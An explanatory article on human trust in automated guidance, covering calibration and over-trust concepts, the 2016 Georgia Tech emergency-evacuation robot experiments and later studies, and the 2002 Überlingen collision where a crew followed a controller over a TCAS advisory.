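# Trust in automated guidance: over-trust in emergencies and reasonable deference to certified institutions

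## What it means to trust automated guidance too much

Automated guidance is direction from a machine about what to do. It can come from satellite navigation, a cockpit collision warning, a fire alarm or a robot that leads visitors through a building. For several decades, psychologists and engineers have studied how people decide whether to follow it, at first mostly with autopilots and factory controls and more recently with robots. People sometimes follow a machine that is wrong, which researchers often attribute to over-trust, but they also ignore correct guidance. Over-trust is hard to tell from sensible reliance because most users cannot test the machine and must judge it by other things, such as its past behaviour, its maker's name or a certificate.

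Suppose a visitor to an office building steps out of a meeting room into a smoke-filled corridor while an alarm sounds, much as in a 2016 evacuation experiment. An exit sign points down the corridor to the door the visitor came in by a few minutes earlier. A robot standing in the way points in the other direction, and the visitor follows it.

Reliance is acting on a system's guidance, whether or not one trusts it, and this is what the visitor did. Trust is the attitude that a system will help when one is at risk and cannot be sure of the outcome. The two often go together, but the visitor may have followed the robot without trusting it, because other people were going that way or because the smoke left no time to think. Reliability is a property of the robot, and means how often its guidance is right in a given kind of situation. The situation matters because a robot that always finds the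 meeting room may never have guided anyone through smoke.

Another possibility is that the visitor hardly thought about the robot's directions and reasoned that nobody would put such a machine in a public building unless it worked in a fire. This is deference, which means accepting guidance because of who or what stands behind it, without checking its content. Deference often relies on certification, a statement by a body other than the user that a product or process meets a stated standard. It also depends on whether the visitor thinks the directions come from the machine, its programmer or its owner. Researchers call this source orientation.

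### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it or skews their decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse of automation. They defined abuse as designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result, and argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

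Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a fire detector never misses a fire but sounds falsely on one day in a hundred, in a building that has a fire on one day in ten thousand. Over ten thousand days, it will sound once for a fire and about a hundred times for nothing. It is correct on 99 days out of 100, yet about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley complained that the people who set the balance between false alarms and missed events often don't account for how rare the event is. People who stop responding to such an alarm are right that it is usually false, but ignoring it may still kill them.

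Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, adopted the two terms and asked what appropriate reliance would look like. In one of their cases, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefit these might have brought. Lee and See's answer is based on calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability over-trust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which may lead to disuse.

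Suppose a system gives the right direction 70% of the time, and people follow it 95% of the time. If they follow it because they expect it to be right 95% of the time, their trust is poorly calibrated, and they over-trust the system by 25 percentage points.

However, the 95% rate of following does not by itself show that people trust the system too much. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, people cannot tell its good directions from its bad ones, and they would choose correctly half the time on their own. Over 100 occasions, following the system 95 times gives them 69 correct choices, 66.5 from the system and 2.5 from their own judgement. Following it only 70 times, to match its reliability, would give them 64, and following it every time would give them 70, the best they can do. Now suppose they remember a door, so that their own choice is correct 90% of the time. Following the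 system 95 times then gives them 71 correct choices, while ignoring it altogether would give them 90. Calibration concerns what people expect of the system, but how often they should follow it also depends on what else they could do.

People can be wrong about that alternative as easily as about the machine. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a book chapter on how operators choose between automated and manual control, attributes some misuse and disuse to operators failing to recognise that both options exist, or misjudging how useful each one is. A visitor who has forgotten the door in the smoke has made the first error, but may still judge the robot accurately.

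A person can also know a robot's average accuracy and still trust it too much in a particular situation. A robot that is right 70% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time on three quarters of its trips and 10% of the time on the rest. If those are the trips through smoke, a visitor who expects 70% accuracy will trust the robot far too much there. Lee and See use the word specificity for the degree to which trust follows a particular function of a system, or its performance at a particular moment. They separate this from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts an excellent robot and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution.

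Lee and See name three kinds of information that could help people match their trust to what a system can do. Performance is what the system does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. The visitor might have watched the robot find its way earlier, might understand how it picks a route, or might know only that someone put it there for evacuations. Lee and See expect trust to be more fragile when it rests on only one of these. They also note that people can trust someone they have never met solely because of that person's role. For instance, people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, even when they know nothing about a particular engineer's ability. People can defer to a machine for the same kind of reason.

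A general readiness to trust does not seem to be the cause either. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured participants' general complacency about automation. When the system's reliability was constant, the highly complacent participants detected 53.4% of its failures and the others 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using, but they offer this as something to investigate, and one surprising result is weak evidence.

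### Over-trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion

In a column in Communications of the ACM, the robotics researchers Wagner, Borenstein and Howard say that a person over-trusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate the loss if the robot fails, the chance that it will fail, or both. We can write the risk of following guidance as *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the guidance is wrong and *L* is the resulting loss. A visitor following a robot may underestimate *p*, thinking the robot is wrong one time in twenty when it is wrong six times in twenty. Or they may have the error rate right but underestimate *L*, expecting a wrong turn to add a minute's walk when it leads to a dead end filling with smoke.

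A definition based only on capability does not easily account for this second visitor. Someone who knows exactly how often the robot errs is well calibrated, yet Wagner, Borenstein and Howard would say that they over-trust it. The two accounts are consistent if the trust that a given reliability warrants falls as the stakes rise. A robot that is right 70% of the time is reliable enough to follow to a meeting room, where a mistake does little harm, but not to follow out of a fire when one remembers where a door is. Over-trust is then more trust than the system's reliability warrants, given what the person stands to lose.

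Not everyone uses the word this way. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that came out of a 2020 workshop, reports that participants found it hard to settle on necessary and sufficient conditions for over-trust. They agreed that it involves expecting more of a system than it can deliver, and they separated it from complacency, in which a person merely stops paying attention. A visitor who never looks at the exit sign is complacent, while one who looks at it and concludes that the robot must have better information may be over-trusting the robot.

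Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information from other sources, such as an exit sign or one's own memory. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard regard trust in "intelligent" machines as a more extreme version of it. The word "bias" implies an error, but favouring the better of two sources is not an error, and whether the machine is the better one is usually in dispute. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person, often after seeing the algorithm fail.

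### How users infer reliability from cues

All of these definitions compare a person's attitude with a fact about the system that the person cannot observe directly. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, built their Trustworthiness Assessment Model around this difficulty. They drew on the psychology of how people judge one another. People infer that a stranger is extraverted from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Users, they argue, estimate a system's trustworthiness from cues in the same way, because they can never observe it directly.

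The model therefore separates actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system's characteristics, such as reliability, meet a particular person's standards for a particular task. Perceived trustworthiness is that person's estimate of it. Standards vary from person to person. A novice who wants a diagnostic aid that does better than they would alone may be well served by one that is 85% accurate, while an expert with the same wish may need 95%. Reliability can also differ between users. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a system that classifies melanoma correctly 95% of the time on light skin and 80% of the time on dark skin. If two patients both ask for 90%, the system meets that standard for the one with light skin but not for the one with dark skin.

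Whether the estimate is right depends on two things about the system and two about the user. The corridor example below shows how they might apply.

- **Relevance.** The cue has to be a good indicator of what the visitor wants to know. The robot's results in fire drills would be. A humanlike shape would not, because a manufacturer can give that to any robot, whatever it can do.
- **Availability.** The visitor has to be able to get at the cue. The drill results may exist, in a file in the safety manager's office.
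- **Detection.** The visitor has to notice it. Smoke, fear and haste all make this harder.
- **Utilisation.** The visitor has to interpret the cue and give it the right weight. Perhaps the robot took a wrong turn on the way to the meeting room. That could mean that its navigation is broken, or only that somebody had entered the wrong room number.

People infer a machine's reliability partly from social cues, which are features of appearance, manner, role or setting. These cues are easy to notice even when they have little to do with how well the machine works, and good evidence of its reliability is often found elsewhere.

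The model also covers evidence that comes from other people. A designer tests a system and publishes accuracy figures, and a certification body reviews them, perhaps runs its own tests, and issues a label. A manager buys the system after seeing the label, and an employee sees the manager's confidence. Schlicker and colleagues call this kind of evidence a secondary cue because it conveys somebody's assessment of the system, whereas a primary cue comes from the system itself. Secondary cues save people a lot of work that most could not do themselves, but each cue reflects the standards of whoever produced it. A label may certify that a robot does not run into people, and a visitor may read it as an assurance about escape routes. People can also falsify secondary cues deliberately, and Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Users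 who rely on secondary cues have to judge the people who produced them as well as the machine.

In the model, a person becomes willing to trust a system once the perceived evidence in its favour passes a threshold, which is lower for people who trust easily. Whether they then act on that trust depends on a second threshold, which varies with the perceived risks and benefits. Schlicker and colleagues add that time pressure or conformity can produce behaviour that only looks like trust. An experimenter who counts how many people follow a robot is therefore measuring only the final step, the action, and has to infer the earlier ones.

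The model is a conceptual proposal that draws on earlier experiments and leaves open how people combine cues. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues tried to apply it in *Trustworthy enough?*, holding 51 interviews with 65 people about a virtual doctor that ran on a large language model. Reported trust ranged from none to complete, with many participants trusting only on conditions, and the involvement of third parties in developing and testing the system had a crucial influence on their assessments. Interviews like these show what people say they weigh when they have time to reflect, unlike in an emergency such as a smoke-filled corridor.

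### Bad outcomes and unreasonable decisions

Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish accurate assessments from justified ones. An assessment is accurate if it matches the system, and justified if the person appropriately used the cues they had and noticed. A justified assessment can be inaccurate, because an otherwise capable system may perform badly in a situation where nothing available to the user reveals this. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing such a user of lacking calibrated trust, and would rather ask how designers could have made the missing cue available.

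Suppose the robot led the visitor into a dead end. This does not by itself show over-trust. Perhaps robots of this type guide people correctly in 99 fires out of 100, and the visitor believed as much. The visitor's trust then matched the robot's reliability, and the visitor was unlucky. Or perhaps the visitor had no confidence in the robot and followed it because smoke had already hidden the door. Even when there is over-trust, it can be a reasonable mistake. Suppose the robot was unreliable in smoke, but it had worked flawlessly all morning, it carried a fire authority's certificate, and the visitor had no way of learning more. The visitor over-trusted the robot, because the trust exceeded the robot's reliability, but had good reasons for trusting it.

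A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. A visitor who had watched the robot fail repeatedly and could see a clear way to the door, but followed the robot anyway, might still get out.

An observer who knows only that the robot was wrong and the visitor followed it cannot tell these visitors apart. Whether following was reasonable depends on what the visitor had seen the robot do, who appeared to vouch for it, what other information about the way out was available, how much time the visitor had to use that information, and how serious the consequences of a wrong turn would have been.

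## Simulated emergencies in which people followed faulty robots and false alarms

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology that tested whether people who had just watched a robot navigate badly would still follow it out of a building that seemed to be on fire. Nearly everyone followed it from the smoke-filled corridor. The researchers had expected them to refuse, because many people in the group's experiments on computer screens had abandoned a robot after a single mistake.

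### The 2016 corridor experiment

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Without mentioning a fire, they told the volunteers that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also said they were testing the robot's ability to guide people.

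Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the robot as brightly coloured, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher steered it, so its mistakes were deliberate. It led some volunteers directly to the conference room, but took others into the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice.

While each volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

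All 26 participants in the main study followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

The other 16 people took part in small exploratory variants, in which the robot failed in other ways. In one variant, the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Six people faced the dark room, according to Gizmodo. Two squeezed past a couch to get in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

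Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. Subtracting the results from the main study and the dark room leaves those for the other ten people, including the ones who heard that the robot had broken down.

| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
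| Guided well, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided badly, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Failed in other ways, including apparent breakdown | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The published counts differ slightly. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) says that 27 of the 29 people who had seen some failure "followed or stood by the robot", which leaves two who walked away, while Robinette counted three. That difference hardly matters, but the quoted phrase combines people who followed the robot with people who stood still. Someone who stands still next to a robot pointing at a dark room may be confused or waiting for it to do something more sensible. Only two of the six people the robot directed to the dark room did what it told them to.

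The dark room is nevertheless the experiment's best test of over-trust, because people there could see for themselves that the guidance was bad. In the main study the guidance was not obviously bad, since the robot pointed to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway that people had come in by. Gizmodo also notes that people may have thought the robot was sending them to the best exit, for instance because the fire was close to the door they knew. The robot's earlier mistake was a reason to doubt it, but a person who went the other way would have walked towards the entrance through smoke of unknown origin.

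### What participants noticed and believed

Wagner, Robinette and Howard consider several reasons why people followed a robot they had seen fail. One is that people did not think a detour on the way to a meeting room indicated how the robot would behave in a fire. The researchers doubt this because most participants said they had recognised the mistake, but someone can notice a mistake and still consider it irrelevant. Participants might have thought that a machine with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side could be good at finding exits even if it was poor at finding meeting rooms. They had seen no evidence of this, so they would have been guessing, largely from the label.

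Many participants said they did not notice the exit sign and had paid attention almost entirely to the robot. This makes the result harder to interpret as automation bias, since people cannot favour a robot over a sign they have not seen. They knew of another way out, having walked in through it, but may not have thought of it. Wagner and colleagues hold that a situation calls for trust only if the person realises there is a choice, and concede that this one may not have qualified.

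The questionnaires do not establish whether people trusted the robot. Of the participants, 81% indicated that following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this afterwards from their own behavior. If so, the answers show only that participants relied on the robot, which the researchers had already observed.

It is also unclear how many participants believed there was a fire. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. A participant who correctly guessed that the alarm was false would have expected little harm from following a bad robot, and might have followed it out of politeness or curiosity. That would be a sensible response to a staged alarm, so we could learn little from it about how people respond to a real one.

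Disbelief is unlikely to explain everything, because participants followed the robot whether or not they described the experiment as realistic. The researchers also could not have removed the doubt altogether, because ethics rules forbid putting people in real danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the group, explains that a sham emergency may hurt someone who panics if it is convincing, but produces data of uncertain value if it is not, and that people who have signed up for an experiment are hard to convince.

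### Sample size, comparison groups and obedience

Forty-two people is a small sample, and the most important comparison involves only 13 on each side. If 80% of people would follow a robot that had just guided them badly, all 13 would still do so about one time in 18. The effect of the earlier failure would have been statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5% level) only if at least five of the 13 had refused. The experiment therefore can't show that bad guidance made no difference, but it does make a very large difference unlikely. If half of all people abandoned a robot after a failure, the chance of all 13 following it would be 1 in 8,192.

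The sample was also narrow, consisting mostly of students who followed a university project's robot on a university campus. Older people, people with children to look after and people who know the building well might behave differently. According to the press release, education and demographics were among the factors the researchers hoped to study next.

Every participant met a robot, so the experiment does not show what people would have done with only the alarm and the exit signs. It also did not test a human guide or a lit arrow in the robot's place. *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, by Robinette and Howard, describes a study by Benthorn that helps fill the first gap. Volunteers wore headsets that played an alarm and told them to leave an Ikea store. When the nearby emergency doors were closed, people preferred to leave through the front of the store. When a nearby door was open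 and they could see outdoors, they were more likely to take it, whatever the distance. If the Georgia Tech volunteers were similar, then without a robot many of them would have gone back the way they came, and the robot did change where they went. The missing comparison with a lit arrow is more serious, because people might have followed any bright object that pointed somewhere. In that case, the result has little to do with trust in robots.

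People may also have been obeying the experimenter. The volunteers had agreed to follow this robot and knew that the researchers were testing its guidance, so when it pointed down the corridor, following it may have seemed like the next part of the task. Some may also have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger. They would then have been deferring to the university, and could have done so even if they had a low opinion of the robot.

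The variant with the apparent breakdown partly addresses this worry, because the experimenter personally told people that the robot did not work. At most one of them left by the marked exit. But people may have thought someone had repaired the robot when it lit up and started pointing, and the groups were tiny.

Wagner and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them opened the door anyway. They had not agreed to take part in a robot study when the robot approached them, so they are less likely to have complied to please an experimenter. They also hardly trusted the robot, so people seem to comply with robots for reasons other than trust.

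### Virtual evacuations in which failure reduced following

The corridor experiment was one of a series that ran over four years and involved more than 2,168 people. Most of them took part through a computer and behaved quite differently from the people in the corridor.

In the early study by Robinette and Howard, 15 male students evacuated a virtual shopping mall on their own computers. Each completed seven scenarios, one without a robot and six in which one of two robots pointed to one of three exits. Every student followed a robot at least twice, but only five did so all six times. Most followed the robot in the first few scenarios and then tended to leave by the exit they thought was closest. Six said they had followed the robots until they understood the building better. Four said they stopped trusting the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit to reach one further away. The real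 robot later did something similar in the corridor. Repetition probably explains part of the decline, since the students were tired of the game by the seventh scenario.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports a larger pair of experiments that isolated the effect of a robot's failure. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant had to find the way out of two virtual mazes that resembled office floors, and chose before each maze whether to have a robot guide them. An efficient robot went straight to the exit, a circuitous one wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, and an incorrect one stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. The robot behaved the same way in both mazes, but participants did not know that it would.

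In the first experiment, 106 people played for a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and ran out after 90. In the first maze, 84.9% chose to use the robot. Among them, 42 of the 60 whose robot had failed chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 whose robot had been efficient, a difference that was not statistically significant. Self-reported trust, however, fell by 53% after a failure. Of the 42 people who went back to a robot that had failed them, 20 said that they did not trust it or that trust had nothing to do with their choice. Twelve of those 20 said they were curious, and others thought the robot did better than they would alone. These 20 people relied on the robot without trusting it because a wrong turn cost them so little.

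The second experiment replaced the bonus with survival in a simulated emergency. The screen told 129 new participants to act as they would in a real emergency, and a countdown showed the time they had left to get out. Participants also learned that about half of the people without a robot had survived. In the first maze, 69.8% chose the robot, about 15 percentage points fewer than in the bonus version, and many participants said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. Among those who had used the robot, half stopped using it after it failed, while 29 out of 30 used it again after it guided them efficiently. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made no significant difference.

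These participants were not especially alert to failure while following the robot. In pilot tests, the researchers tried a robot that searched the whole maze except where the exit was, then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped several kinds of failure because people took too long to realise anything was wrong. In the main experiments, people gave up the robot after the maze, when a screen asked whether they wanted to use it again.

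The mazes also differed from the corridor in that the robot had already failed at exactly the job it was about to do again. Wagner and colleagues describe a later virtual version that removed this difference. A robot led the participant from the entrance of a virtual office building to a meeting room by a needlessly roundabout route. The participant filled in a survey, then an emergency began, and the robot came back and offered to show the way out. People who had seen it get lost were much less likely to follow it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, also used a simulated office evacuation to test whether apologies and promises restore trust after a mistake.

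In both the virtual office and the real corridor, a robot lost its way to a meeting room and then offered to lead people out of a simulated fire, but people's reactions to its failure in one setting were the opposite of those in the other.

### Why the corridor results differed

The researchers' main explanation is that real emergencies change how people think. In the press release, they suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that people in emergencies become complacent and willing to accept directions, and add that adrenaline may fix people's attention on the most obvious route, which in the corridor was the one the robot was pointing to.

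*The Development of Overtrust*, a study of human–robot interaction, suggests that people trust a faulty robot more when their health depends on it, perhaps because danger makes them want to hand over responsibility.

Danger does not explain this result well, however. Some of those who followed the robot said they did not feel in immediate danger, and people who found the fire unrealistic followed it too. In the maze experiments, describing the task as an emergency made people less willing to choose the robot and quicker to stop using it. A threat on a screen is much weaker than smoke in a corridor, and the effect may reverse once the threat feels real. But in that case, calm people in the corridor should have behaved more like the maze participants, and there is no sign that they did.

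Physical presence may matter more. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it told them to over a video link. That experiment involved no fire or time pressure. If people find a robot harder to ignore when it is in front of them, this could explain much of the difference between the corridor and on-screen results.

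Another plausible cause is the way the experiments presented the choice. Online participants had to answer whether they wanted the robot, which probably made them think about how it had performed last time. Nobody asked the people in the corridor, who opened a door, saw a robot pointing and went where it pointed. The pilot participants who followed a lost robot for a quarter of an hour behaved in much the same way, even though they were sitting safely at home. This explanation fits the reports that people in the corridor did not notice the exit sign, and it could hold even if they had little confidence in the robot.

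No experiment has separated these explanations. The corridor and the virtual office differed in the robot's presence, the smoke, how people made their choice and probably the kind of people who took part. A direct test would be inexpensive for this kind of research. The robot in the corridor could ask half the participants whether they wanted its help, and simply point for the other half.

### Later experiments

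Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that researchers cannot assume simulation results will carry over to real emergencies and must support them with experiments using real robots. Outside his own group's research, he knew of only one evacuation experiment that tested a physical robot with human participants, and in it the robot led about 12% of the evacuees to follow its guidance. This result is a reason not to treat near-universal following as a general fact about people and robots.

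Wagner's group, by then at Pennsylvania State University, staged more alarms with physical robots. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes the procedure. A smoke alarm goes off without warning during what participants take to be an ordinary experiment, and they can either follow the robot's directions to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they came. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* reports that 112 people took part and that 95.28% followed the robot's guidance. No whole number out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the researchers may have left a few participants out of the calculation.

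This is the best evidence that the high rate of following in 2016 was not a fluke of a small sample. It is weaker evidence about over-trust, because the experiment compared individuals with groups, and two ways of organising the robots, so the overall figure does not show whether people follow a robot that has just failed. If a robot works, its designers would want people to follow it to an unfamiliar exit when an alarm sounds.

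In the group's simulations, when a crowd ran towards a different exit from the one the robot indicated, most participants followed the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that participants in a virtual emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions. The volunteers in the 2016 corridor had no crowd to watch, which may be another reason why they followed the robot so readily.

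In 2022, Wagner and colleagues published a virtual-reality design that addresses some of the weaknesses of the corridor experiment. Participants first meet a physical robot, then put on a headset and see virtual copies of the robot and the room. Special footwear lets them walk through the simulation. During a tour of several buildings, the robot tells them that they may leave by any exit and has them practise by leading the way out of one building. Everyone therefore knows before the emergency that they do not have to follow the robot. The robot then makes two obvious navigation errors, and shortly afterwards either a fire breaks out or a gunman enters the building. In both cases the robot leads people away from clearly marked exits. The researchers planned to use eye-tracking to see whether participants had looked at the exit signs, because in 2016 they could only ask them.

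The 2022 paper sets out this design without results and predicts that people will tend to follow the robot even when it is unreliable. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, the abstract of a talk (Wagner, 2024), still concludes that people tend to over-trust robots and rely on them when they should not. The physical experiments behind that view support the claim that people rely on robots. The most direct evidence from a real corridor that they should not have done so still comes from the six people who faced the dark room. No independent team seems to have repeated the 2016 experiment.

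## Real emergencies in which people followed or overrode automated guidance

Much of what we know about automated guidance in real emergencies comes from accident investigations and inquiries into false alarms. These cases avoid a problem with experiments, in which participants may follow guidance to please the experimenter. However, investigators write far more about disasters than about flights on which the crew followed a warning and landed safely, so their reports can show how people came to follow the wrong guidance, but not how often people do.

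In 2002, the crew of a passenger jet received conflicting guidance from a machine and a person, and followed the person, although the machine was correct. This case, one of the most thoroughly documented, is almost the reverse of the corridor experiment.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing courses at about 36,000 ft, near Lake Constance in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The planes collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

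Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which works without any equipment on the ground. A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, bearing and altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time until the other aircraft is at its closest. At the height these two were flying, if another aircraft is on course to pass too close, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest point. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, they hear an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. The system is designed for pilots to react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute.

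When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories over the transponder link, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The Boeing was about 50 ft lower than the Tupolev over Überlingen. TCAS avoids making flight paths cross when it can, so the Boeing's advisory was to descend and the Tupolev's was to climb.

The controller noticed the conflict at almost the same moment. His instruction to the Tupolev to descend ended just as the advisories began.

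| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Crew hear "traffic, traffic" | Crew hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 ft | |
| 36 | Crew start to descend and hear "climb, climb" | Crew hear "descend, descend" and start to descend within two seconds |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
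| 22 | | Crew hear "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tell the controller about their TCAS descent, but he does not hear |
| 8 | Crew hear "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that the TCAS advisory contradicted the controller's instruction. Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot pointed out that it was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?" The controller's second call then interrupted them. When "increase climb" sounded, the copilot objected again, but he had no official duty on that flight and was sitting behind the pilot in command, who was an instructor and the airline's chief pilot. The BFU concluded that the pilot in command had no doubt the controller was right.

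Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. By a rough calculation, after a five-second reaction and a few seconds to build up vertical speed, one aircraft would have climbed about 700 ft and the other descended about 700 ft before their paths crossed, leaving about 1,400 ft between them.

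The controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev descended about 1,100 ft before the collision. Each instruction was adequate by itself, but the aircraft collided because the Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, as their training required, while the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller. Both crews would have survived if both had followed TCAS.

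TCAS can also reverse its advisories during an encounter. The version these aircraft carried could do so only after they had moved more than 100 ft apart in the new direction, which never happened because they were descending almost together. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent changes of direction would make pilots trust the system less. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, a modification that engineers had developed before the accident would have produced a reversal, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

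### Why the controller did not know about the advisories

TCAS could have sent its advisories to air traffic control automatically, but nobody had activated that function, so the controller depended on pilots telling him by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. Their copilot had gone to the lavatory shortly before the alarm, so the commander began the descent alone, and then the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. When it was free, both Boeing pilots began speaking at once, which made the start of their message unintelligible. The rest coincided with a call from an Airbus on another frequency, which the controller was handling from the next desk.

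The controller's radar did not help, because the picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. Twenty seconds before the collision, it showed the Boeing 100 ft below its assigned height, which was within normal tolerance. The next update came eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, decided that he had solved the problem and turned his attention to the Airbus.

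He was also doing several people's work. The other controller on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the computer system had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and had switched off the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the conflict on their own equipment more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

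The company, Skyguide, had received a warning in May of the previous year, 2001, when the same controller allowed two aircraft to come too close. Investigators found that the lack of a second controller had made the situation worse. Skyguide held a 30-minute debriefing with him and added a distance scale to its radar screens. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide was the most widely criticised party in the accident report and accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

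The Tupolev's crew could not have known any of this. They heard a licensed controller speaking calmly and had good general reasons to trust him, but he was much less reliable that night than controllers usually are. In Lee and See's terms, the crew's trust lacked specificity. They erred because they relied on an institution whose safeguards had lapsed, which can happen as easily when people defer to a human as when they defer to a machine.

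The TCAS resolution advisory was the crew's one clue that the controller might not have the situation under control. TCAS issues these advisories only when the usual means of keeping aircraft apart, including air traffic control, are not working well enough. But the controller had just mentioned the crossing traffic, so the crew knew he had seen the conflict. They could easily have thought that his instruction would resolve it and that the advisory did not yet reflect the instruction.

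### What the pilots' manuals told them to do

The crew's documents gave them little help in choosing between the controller's instruction and the TCAS advisory. One passage of the Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and correctly carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. A third listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

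The word "backup" can mean a system used only when the main one has failed, or one that acts even when the main one seems to be working. A pilot who understood TCAS in the first sense would follow the controller as long as the controller was giving instructions. But TCAS was designed as a last line of defence, which is the second sense, and the BFU argued that the guide had failed to make this clear.

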